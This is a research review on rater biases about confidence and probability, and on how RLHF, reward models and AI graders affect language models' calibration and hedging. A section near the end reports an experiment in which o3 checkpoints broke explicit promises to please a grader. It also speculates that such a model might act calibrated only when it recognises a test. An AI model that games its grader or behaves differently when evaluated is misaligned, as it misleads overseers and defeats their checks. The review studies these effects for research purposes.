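Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied whether people judge a decision by its outcome in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In five studies, undergraduates judged medical decisions and monetary gambles after reading the outcomes. In one case, a surgeon decided to perform a heart operation that had an 8% risk of death. Participants rated the thinking behind the decision as better when the patient lived than when the patient died, though the surgeon had known the same facts in both versions. When asked, participants tended to say that outcomes should not count. Telling raters to ignore the outcome may therefore have little effect.

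These participants graded decisions rather than probabilities. The simplest version of their error applied to forecasts would be a fixed bonus for being on the right side of 50%. This would not distort forecasts, because an honest report of 70% would earn the bonus as often as a report of 100%. Raters would distort forecasts if they gave more credit to the bolder of two forecasts on the right side.

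Wording can also affect which forecaster people judge to be more right. *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025), a lecture on decades of research into probability words, describes two forecasters of the oil price. One said it was "possible" that the price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. In another group, which read that the price had reached $20, two thirds thought the first forecaster was more right. "Possible" points towards the event and "not quite certain" points away from it, and this direction mattered more to the second group than the probability the words implied.

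### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) used 11 studies with 4,806 participants to challenge the conclusion, which the studies of advisers might suggest, that people dislike any admission of uncertainty. It separated how sure the adviser sounded from how certain the advice itself was, which earlier experiments had often mixed.

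Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes studies, most of which asked participants to predict the results of basketball or baseball games on the day of play. Participants first read advice based on well-calibrated betting markets. Some advisers began with "I am not sure". Separately, some made flat predictions, such as that the Chicago Cubs would win, while others gave a 57% chance or a range of scores, or said one result was more likely. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

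Participants marked down advisers who said they were not sure, but they did not mark down uncertain advice in general. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an academic who makes population projections, quotes the detailed results:

- Participants rated an exact chance, such as 57%, above a flat prediction.
- They rated advice in the form "I am X% confident" the same as a flat prediction.
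- They rated "will probably win" below a flat prediction.
- When one adviser gave a flat prediction and the other an approximate percentage, more than four in five chose the adviser who gave the percentage.

In a later paper, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured whether people act on uncertain advice. Across 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people first made their own numerical prediction and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. In all but one study, they were more likely to follow the advice if it came with a confidence interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. In most of the studies, participants could earn more for accurate predictions, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

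These results are strong evidence that raters won't punish a model for giving probabilities, but much weaker evidence that they will prefer honest probabilities to inflated ones. Gaertig and Simmons mainly compared a number with an unqualified prediction, whereas a forecaster in training usually has to state a number, so the rater chooses between, say, 70% and 90%. In one of their laboratory studies, the preference for uncertain advice grew as the stated probability rose. This is compatible with Bagchi and Ince's finding, and raters with that preference would still reward a model for raising its numbers.

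Calling a claim certain can also make it less believable. Teigen reports that people found a plain statement that Jack has two cars more believable than a statement that it is certain he has two, perhaps because mentioning certainty suggests that someone has doubted the claim. In another experiment, 79% of participants called it "likely" that a road would cost between 100 and 110 million dollars, although the chart they were shown gave that range only a 16% chance. Few used the word for equally probable costs at either end of the chart. A rater who reads "likely" in an answer may therefore judge how typical the outcome seems rather than how probable it is.

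### When raters can see who was right

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues challenged the confidence heuristic in a different way in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007). In two experiments, college students read testimony from witnesses who differed in confidence. An error could damage a confident witness's credibility more than an unsure witness's. The researchers concluded that listeners consider both how confident a witness is and whether that confidence fits what the witness knows.

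Sah and colleagues tried to explain why these students punished misplaced confidence although Price and Stone's had rewarded it. Their participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with help from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Confident advisers averaged 95% confidence in their estimates, and unsure advisers averaged 30%. Half of each group were right on five photographs in a row, and the other half were wrong on all five.

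In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. Confidence raised the average credibility rating of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 on a five-point scale, and lowered that of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23. Accuracy affected these ratings more than confidence did, and only accuracy affected how far participants moved their own estimates towards the advice.

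A second study, with 377 participants, varied whether they received feedback on the adviser's accuracy. Those who received none could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. They rated confident advisers modestly higher than unsure ones (3.54 versus 3.20), but confidence had a larger effect on how far they followed the advice. On average, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's.

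Other participants could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. Only 44% ever did so, including 53% of those with an unsure adviser and 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence therefore made advice more persuasive and made people less likely to discover that it was wrong. An RLHF rater who has to spend unpaid time checking a claim is in a similar position.

Feedback protects less against slight exaggeration than these studies might suggest. An adviser who is 95% confident and wrong five times in a row is easy to catch. But a forecaster who always says 80% and is right 70% of the time has about a 53% chance of getting at least four of the first five questions right, which would match or beat the stated 80%. Sah and colleagues suggest that this may be why Price and Stone's students did not punish their overconfident adviser, who exaggerated by only 15 points.

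### Reflective raters

Raters also differ in how they interpret confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People with high scores tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident advisers more expert, unless the situation suggested that high certainty was reasonable. The pattern appeared whether participants judged one forecaster or chose between forecasters, on topics including finance, product performance and sport.

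This comparison of moderate with high confidence is closer to a developer's problem than a comparison of a percentage with a flat prediction. The result also means that the average taste for confidence depends on who the raters are. Suppose half of a group adds the confidence bonus λ|p − ½| with λ = 0.2, and the other, more reflective half mildly dislikes confidence, with λ = −0.1. The average λ is 0.05, so the best report for a 70% event is 72.5%. If a developer hired only the reflective half, the best report would be 65%, which is too low. Screening raters can therefore change the bias without removing it, and the developer would need to check the screening test against real outcomes.

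Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. This is a sensible cue, because some questions are harder than others. But raters can't use it if they only compare two answers to a single question, because they need to see the same model's forecasts on several questions.

### What a developer should expect

Most raters who grade probabilities before the event resemble the participants who had no feedback or had to pay for it. They will probably trust a confident forecaster more than an unsure one, and favour a high probability for the event named in the question. The first tendency varies with the rater's habits of thought, and the second with how the question is framed. When raters rely on their own estimates, these will probably be too extreme and give too little weight to base rates. Optimism is a smaller concern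 unless the raters care about the result.

Gaertig and Simmons's work gives reason to doubt that people generally dislike numerical uncertainty. The penalty for sounding unsure depends on phrases such as "I am not sure" and "probably". A model could avoid that penalty by dropping the phrases and leaving its probability unchanged, which would not harm the number's calibration. To distinguish this from exaggeration, a developer can show raters the same sentence with different probabilities, then the same probability in different sentences. Preference datasets offer a separate test of how raters treat hedged text.

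Showing raters the outcomes helps most against large, repeated errors. They can then catch a forecaster who is nearly certain and usually wrong, but they are likely to miss an exaggeration of ten percentage points, and they may reward it if they count how often the forecaster favored the correct outcome. Once the outcomes are known, a computer can calculate the Brier score without raters.

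## Language models' probabilities before and after human-feedback training

If raters' errors about probability pass into models, a model's probabilities should change in a recognisable way during post-training. The best-known comparison of a model's probabilities before and after post-training is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Later researchers have compared more models and also looked at the probabilities that models write out.

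### The GPT-4 graph

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each question, it recorded the probability the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D. It then sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. A perfectly calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal.

OpenAI described the base model as "highly calibrated" and said that post-training hurt calibration significantly. The post-trained model's calibration curve flattens in the middle and is further from the diagonal (perfect calibration) between 60% and 90% than between 10% and 40%.

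The graph shows next-word probabilities, the chance the model gives to each possible next piece of text. These differ from the confidence a model states in its answer. A model that writes "I am 70% sure" may have given "70" a next-word probability of 99%.

The graph also doesn't isolate the effect of human raters, because OpenAI's post-training included rewards from GPT-4 classifiers, which checked, for example, whether the model had refused a harmless request.

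### Did GPT-4 learn a human error?

In a 2023 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* (episode #368), Eliezer Yudkowsky said that RLHF had flattened a well-calibrated graph into the one that humans use. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) made the same argument in *AI #4: Introducing GPT-4*. People naturally think in a few broad categories, such as "highly unlikely", "plausible", "50/50" and "probably", and Mowshowitz saw those categories in the flattened curve. He predicted that RLHF would strengthen other well-known errors too, and proposed testing for them by comparing models before and after training.

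Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop RLHF, disagreed with readers who thought the graph showed exaggerated claims of confidence. He had no inside information but thought OpenAI had almost certainly plotted next-word probabilities, which is what the report's caption describes. If a model gives answer A an 80% chance of being right and answer B a 20% chance, a user would probably want it to answer A every time, or better still "probably A", and not to answer B one time in five. A base model predicts what text comes next, so its next-word probabilities can reflect its uncertainty about the answer. After RLHF, the model chooses what to say, and it should put nearly all its probability on the best answer.

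The arithmetic supports Christiano. Suppose a rater knows the right answers and gives one point for a correct letter and nothing for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability p, its expected reward is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The expected reward rises in a straight line with p, so the best p is 100%. A reward based on the distance between a forecast and the outcome has the same fault. Here, though, the rater has made no error about probability, because the rater saw only a letter and not a probability.

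Christiano conceded that RLHF probably does not amount to a proper scoring rule on factual questions, even when the model states its confidence, because the learned reward does not weigh quantities well. Raters' errors could therefore still distort stated probabilities, whatever explains the graph.

### Undoing the distortion with a temperature

Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic could find the same distortion in its own models. Anthropic researchers had published such a test eight months earlier, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They found that their large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, while models trained further with RLHF looked very badly calibrated. A single adjustment, the same for three different tests, largely fixed this.

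Kadavath and colleagues made the adjustment by raising the temperature to 2.5. The temperature, T, controls how evenly a model spreads its probability across the options. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature above 1 moves probability from the most likely option to the others without changing their order.

A rater who simply rewards correct answers could cause this kind of distortion. The table applies the earlier formula for ideal training with a drift penalty, assuming two possible answers, a well-calibrated base model and β = 1/3.

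| Base model's probability for A | After training | After raising the temperature to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% |

One temperature recovers most of the original probabilities, though not all of them exactly.

Sharpening can also explain why GPT-4's graph is worse at the high end, a pattern that might look like a sign of human categories. OpenAI did not publish a temperature that would correct GPT-4, so suppose the right one is 2.5. An option at 90% after training would then have been between 55% and 71% before, depending on how the other three options share the remaining 10%. An option at 40% would have been between 31% and 46%. Training would have raised some options in the 40% bin and lowered others, so their errors would partly cancel in the average. It would have raised every option in the 90% bin. An option at 10% would have been between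 18% and 29%, so the 10% figure is also wrong, but by less than the 90% figure.

So the graph is weak evidence that GPT-4 learned a human error. It doesn't rule out such an error, because raising the temperature could also undo much of the effect of a preference for confident answers. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature could not fix. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the size of the distortion varies, and developed a method that predicts a separate temperature for each piece of text. It improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

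Raising the temperature does less to reduce the confidence that a model expresses in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models set to the maximum temperature still favoured phrases that express certainty over phrases that express doubt.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Users of a forecasting model usually see only the probability it writes. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained with RLHF could state well-calibrated probabilities. The tests used trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

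Several of the companies did not provide next-word probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated each model's probability for an answer by sampling ten answers and counting how often the commonest one appeared. They compared this with the confidence that the model stated alongside a single guess. In another version, they asked for four guesses, each with a probability, and used the likeliest. These are the calibration errors on the science questions:

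| Model | Ten sampled answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Stated confidence was often better calibrated, but on the misconception questions most of the gain came from asking for several guesses. With one guess, both Claude models' stated confidence was less well calibrated than confidence estimated from their sampled answers. GPT-4's calibration error on these questions was still 0.350 with one guess and 0.198 with four. On the trivia questions, asking GPT-4 to state its confidence in a single guess cut its error from 0.078 to 0.024.

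Tian and colleagues compared two measurements of the same trained model and did not ask base models to state their confidence, so their results can't show whether RLHF had made stated confidence better or worse. Even so, the results made it reasonable in 2023 to hope that RLHF had damaged only the next-word probabilities, and that the model could still report its uncertainty when asked.

### Stated confidence before and after

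Christiano expected a model's stated probabilities to be about as good after RLHF as before, and perhaps modestly better if the training was careful. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) provide a test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, which compares the base and post-trained versions of six open models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on MMLU questions.

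Next-word probabilities became less well calibrated in all six models. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. The researchers also ran the post-trained models without the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The error was still 0.19, so post-training itself, rather than the format, caused most of the increase.

They then presented each of the four options as the answer and asked the model how confident it was, as a percentage, that the option was correct. The average error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. The error rose for every model, and also rose when the models chose from a list of words from "very low" to "very high" instead of giving a percentage. This counts against Christiano's expectation, at least for these models.

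An error of 0.61 is huge, but it doesn't mean that a forecaster's probabilities would be off by 61 points. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that says it is 90% sure of every option has an error of 0.65. It can do this because it rates each option separately, so the ratings don't have to add up to 100% as next-word probabilities for the four letters do. The test therefore measures the model's tendency to endorse any answer it is shown, as well as its overconfidence in the answer it prefers.

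In the same paper, models were on average 18 percentage points more confident in an option when it appeared as the assistant's own answer than when it appeared in the user's message. Raters who like assistants to sound sure could teach a model this habit, but so could the example answers that developers use before any feedback stage, since the assistant is nearly always right in them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration.

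Other explanations also don't involve raters' errors about probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) agrees that post-training harms calibration, but attributes part of the harm to tests that reward guessing by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. However, reward models tend to favour high stated confidence, which suggests that the feedback stage contributes too.

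### When a model's two answers don't add up to 100%

The comparisons so far concern questions with known answers. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, studied uncertain situations closer to forecasting. They wrote 60 short scenarios about such matters as exams, business projects and health. They asked each model for the probability of a good outcome, such as passing the exam, and separately for the probability of the bad one, not passing. The two answers should add up to 100%. In percentage points, each model's score was

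score = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

averaged over the scenarios, leaving out answers of exactly 50%. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

By this measure, 14 of 16 chat models from eight providers were optimistic. Their scores ranged from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The two exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), although the company's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. The scores kept their signs when the researchers changed the language of the questions. When a scenario gave the relevant rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, all the models repeated it correctly and the bias disappeared.

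The "optimism" score is misleadingly named. Its formula simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so it treats good and bad outcomes identically. A model that gives a struggling business a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure scores zero, while a pessimistic model that gives 30% and 90% scores +20 and counts as optimistic. GPT-5.4-mini, which scored +13.1, gave good outcomes an average probability of about 57% and bad outcomes about 56%. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as inflating both probabilities rather than as optimism in the usual sense.

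The score is still useful here because it detects the extra trust in high forecasts that Bagchi and Ince found, which is another error that raters might teach. Raters who gave the bonus μp would raise the sum of a model's two answers to 1 + μ. If that bias were the only cause, a score of +10 would mean μ was 0.1.

### Eleven models before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama ran the same test on eleven pairs of models, each a base model and the chat model its developer made from it, because scores for chat models alone can't show where the error came from.

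| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
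| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the score of every Qwen model and raised the score of every Llama model. In Cho and Koshiyama's terms, it moved the Qwen models towards pessimism and the Llama models towards optimism. Post-training brought the two answers closer to adding up in five of the eleven pairs and further from adding up in six.

The numbers for three base models are less reliable because the models often failed to give a usable answer. Mistral gave one only 11% of the time, and the two Llama 3.1 models about 60% of the time. If each model were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all five Qwen models would fall with a probability of 1/32, and all four Llama models would rise with a probability of 1/16. But models in the same family share much of their data and training, so their results are not independent.

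Even so, it is hard to reconcile scores rising in some model families and falling in others with the simplest version of Yudkowsky's worry as applied to this error. If raters everywhere trusted high numbers, and that preference dominated post-training, the scores should have risen in every family. But they fell in all five Qwen models, by about 14 points or more in three of them.

Qwen3-8B changed by −14 points and Llama-3.1-8B by +20, but raters' preferences could still have pushed both models in the same direction. If those preferences added 10 points to each model, the rest of post-training would have subtracted 24 points from the Qwen model and added 10 to the Llama model. The comparison can't rule that out, because the developers' methods differ in so many ways. Cho and Koshiyama speculate that Qwen's rewards put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, while Gemma 2 learned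 from the outputs of a larger model. The companies may also have used different raters or given them different instructions, so raters' errors could have pushed the models in opposite directions.

The scenarios also have no true answers, so they can't show whether post-training made a model's probabilities more accurate. Qwen3-14B's two probabilities did become more coherent, adding up to 116% before post-training and almost exactly 100% afterwards. But a model that gave an average student a 95% chance of passing an exam and a 5% chance of failing would score perfectly on this test, even if half of such students failed. A bias towards confident forecasts could therefore pass from raters to a model without affecting its score.

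Mowshowitz also predicted that RLHF would make models more prone to the conjunction error, in which adding plausible details to a story makes it seem more likely. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama tested five chat models for this error, and the models made it in at most 10% of cases. The models did much worse at moving a probability steadily in one direction as evidence accumulated, and went the wrong way in 27–47% of cases. Without results for base models, it is unclear whether post-training made either error more or less common.

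To isolate the raters' effect, a developer could train the same base model twice with the same examples and algorithm, changing only the preference data, and compare both models' forecasts with real outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama propose testing the reward models directly, which is cheaper.

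## Preference data and reward models that penalise doubt

A preference dataset records which of two answers a rater chose. Researchers have searched several public datasets for phrases such as "I'm not sure" and counted how often raters rejected the answers containing them. They have also tested the reward models and language models that come later in the training process. These studies mostly used tasks other than forecasting, such as factual questions with known answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about forecasts.

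### How raters treat hedged answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets used to train a public reward model, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers. They counted hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain".

| Wording | Share of rejected texts | Share of chosen texts |
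|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 5.02% | 4.47% |
| Emphatic | 2.95% | 2.72% |

Hedging and emphatic phrases were both slightly more common in the texts that lost. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text about 9% more often than either hedged or emphatic text, and chose hedged text 8% less often than emphatic text. These raters did not show the preference for emphatic over plain text that the confidence heuristic would predict.

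Plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt, sound confident to readers. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

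Raters may also have had good reason to reject hedged answers. When the researchers asked nine language models exam questions, answers with emphatic phrases were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with hedges. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore also reject hedged answers more often than emphatic ones.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* describes a method that breaks answers down into simple concepts and picks out those that predict raters' choices, without starting from a list of phrases. In six widely used datasets, five to ten concepts accounted for much of the predictable part of those choices. The concepts the method found included a dislike of uncertainty.

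### Assertive wording hides mistakes

An experiment can separate tone from content better than counting phrases can. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) told language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the annotators. The models summarised news articles, described products and wrote how-to guides. One group of annotators rated each text's quality from 1 to 5, and another marked its errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates.

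| Tone | Average quality rating | Annotators' factual error rate minus the researchers' |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.95 | −5 points |
| Ordinary | 3.75 | −16 points |
| Assertive | 3.84 | −22 points |

The annotators missed factual errors in text of every tone, but most often in assertive text. They also reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious text. So these annotators misjudged which texts were accurate, as well as preferring confident ones.

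The quality ratings fell by 0.80 for cautious text and rose by only 0.09 for assertive text, which fits the pattern in the preference datasets. Refusals may explain some of the fall, because the cautious instruction raised the share of outright refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and annotators dislike them. The error comparison excludes refusals.

### The penalty grows in the reward model

Zhou and colleagues also tested the reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on the four datasets. They used it to score replies to questions about capital cities. The replies used 30 common phrases, such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

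Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain reply 99.7% of the time. Their actual choices were much closer to even. If they chose the plain reply 55% of the time, the corresponding reward gap would be only 0.2.

Leng and colleagues tested confidence stated as numbers instead of phrases, which is closer to forecasting. They took answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and attached a random confidence score to each, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even if the answer was bad. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer had a high one, the reward models rated the worse answer above the better one much more often than they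 did without scores.

Newer reward models have the same fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five of them, including the OpenAssistant model and the leader on the updated test, RewardBench2. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model, they argue, should rank the possible answers in this order:

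correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Their accuracy at scoring correct answers above wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained a hedge.

### Where the extra penalty comes from

The reward model may be exaggerating a small preference against hedging in its data. Real answers differ in many ways besides hedging, which pulls the win rate towards 50% and makes the raters' dislike of hedging look weaker than it is. This explains only a little of the difference between 0.2 and 5.89. Even if those other differences had a standard deviation of 3 points of reward, a win rate of 55% would imply a hedging penalty of only about 0.4. The test replies were also very short and unlike most of the training data, so the reward model may have scored them inaccurately.

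Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) that reward models rely too heavily on other surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They rewrote answers to increase one feature while changing little else, then compared people's choices with a reward model's. On average, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive correlation with the reward model's (+0.36).

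Yet the reward models' preference for these features had some basis in the training data. For example, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. As with length, the reward models may have learned to reward jargon instead of the expertise that often accompanies it.

A reward model could also use hedging as a shortcut for judging whether an answer is correct. If hedged answers in the data are more often wrong, a reward model that can't check facts will predict raters' choices better by scoring those answers lower, even if the raters have no bias against doubt. The shortcut fails when a correct answer contains a hedge, as in the audit by Fein and colleagues.

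Reward models' preference for high confidence scores needs a different explanation, because Leng and colleagues note that existing datasets generally lack both requests for a confidence score and answers that give one. A reward model trained on few answers containing "Confidence: 2" has to extrapolate, perhaps from hedged prose. The number's meaning does seem to affect the reward somewhat, since the preference for high confidence scores was weaker when the researchers left out the instruction explaining the scale.

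Raters' dislike of doubt therefore probably contributes to the penalty on hedged prose, but the bias towards high confidence scores may come more from missing data. A developer could test the raters' influence by training the reward model twice, once on all the data and once without the pairs in which only one answer hedges. If the second model penalised doubt just as heavily, the raters' choices between hedged and plain answers would not be the main cause.

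### AI graders

Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove the penalty for doubt, and can make it worse. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as graders by adding common hedges and emphatic phrases to existing answers. Each grader saw a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark right or wrong. The table gives the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each grader marked as correct.

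| Grader | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Nine people marked a sample of 100 answers from the same collection, with three people for each wording. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Unlike Hosking's annotators, they had a reference answer, so they had little need to judge by tone. Most of the AI graders gave hedged answers lower marks even though they had the reference answer too.

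The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse a comparison between models. When Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, it chose GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. With hedges added to GPT-4o's answers, that share fell to 22.8%. The hedges lowered GPT-4o's score on the Bradley–Terry scale by about 1.6 points, roughly eight times the penalty estimated from human choices in the preference datasets.

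These graders date from 2024, and the larger models were generally less sensitive to wording, so current graders may do better. GPT-4o's results also varied by task. When it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to an instruction, hedging the correct one lowered its accuracy only from 93.3% to 88.3%. Developers who use AI graders can run the same check on their own task by adding hedges to answers they know are correct.

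### Stated confidence after training

Leng and colleagues also looked for the bias in trained models. They first compared two public models before and after preference training, one trained with a reward model and the other by direct preference optimisation. The models' confidence scores on commonsense questions were spread over much of the scale before this training and clustered near the top afterwards.

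The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B themselves. In one version, no training prompt asked for a confidence score. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and an ordinary reward model scored the whole reply, including the confidence score. The results are averages over six tests in which the model answered without showing its reasoning.

| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
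|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 51% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| After RLHF | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| After RLHF with confidence scores | 54% | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Ordinary RLHF slightly reduced the calibration error. The model was already very confident, so becoming more accurate narrowed the gap.

Training that included confidence scores did more damage. On the tests of arithmetic and counting objects, the model's calibration error equalled the share of questions it got wrong (0.895 and 0.497), and its AUC was 0.50. A model that claims 10 out of 10 confidence on every question would get these results. The hypothetical raters who liked confidence also cared about accuracy, which stopped the forecaster at 80%, but a reward model that favours a higher number even on wrong answers sets no such limit.

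Mistral-7B changed much less under the same treatment, with its average calibration error rising from 0.40 to 0.41. The researchers had trained it with a fifth of the learning rate and a drift penalty that started five times as strong, which may explain the difference.

The wording of models' answers shifts in the same direction as their numbers. Zhou and colleagues found that base models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and that models trained with human feedback did the reverse. Raters slightly favoured plain text over emphatic text, but most of the prompts steered the models away from plain text by asking them to express their certainty. The OpenAssistant reward model scored emphatic replies 2.68 points above hedged ones.

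### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also pick up a grader's errors more generally, by learning to work out what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the automated grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other read the opposite. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often they broke it.

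| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Their responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

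The experiment used an automated grader and no forecasts. If the result carries over, a forecaster that believes its graders like boldness might exaggerate even on questions unlike any in its training. It would also be hard to audit, because it might give calibrated probabilities whenever it recognised a calibration test. Researchers could test whether the result carries over by using the same method with documents about a grader who rewards bold forecasts and documents about one who rewards calibrated forecasts.

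### Removing the penalty from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the reward from that list. The researchers average h over a set of hedged answers, average it again over the same answers without hedges, and subtract one average from the other. Rescaled to length one, the difference gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then remove the part of h that lies along it:

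new h = h − α(p · h)p

The number α sets how much of the average penalty for hedging to remove. If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, the correction multiplies the average effect of a hedge by 1 − α. Setting α to 1 then removes the average penalty, but a hedge can still raise or lower the reward on a particular question.

The results fit this account. After the correction, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where that ranking was wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%.

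Fein and colleagues also applied the method to stated confidence, labelling answers "low", "medium" or "high". They measured the correlation between the label that earned the highest reward and whether the reward model had identified the right answer.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
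| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
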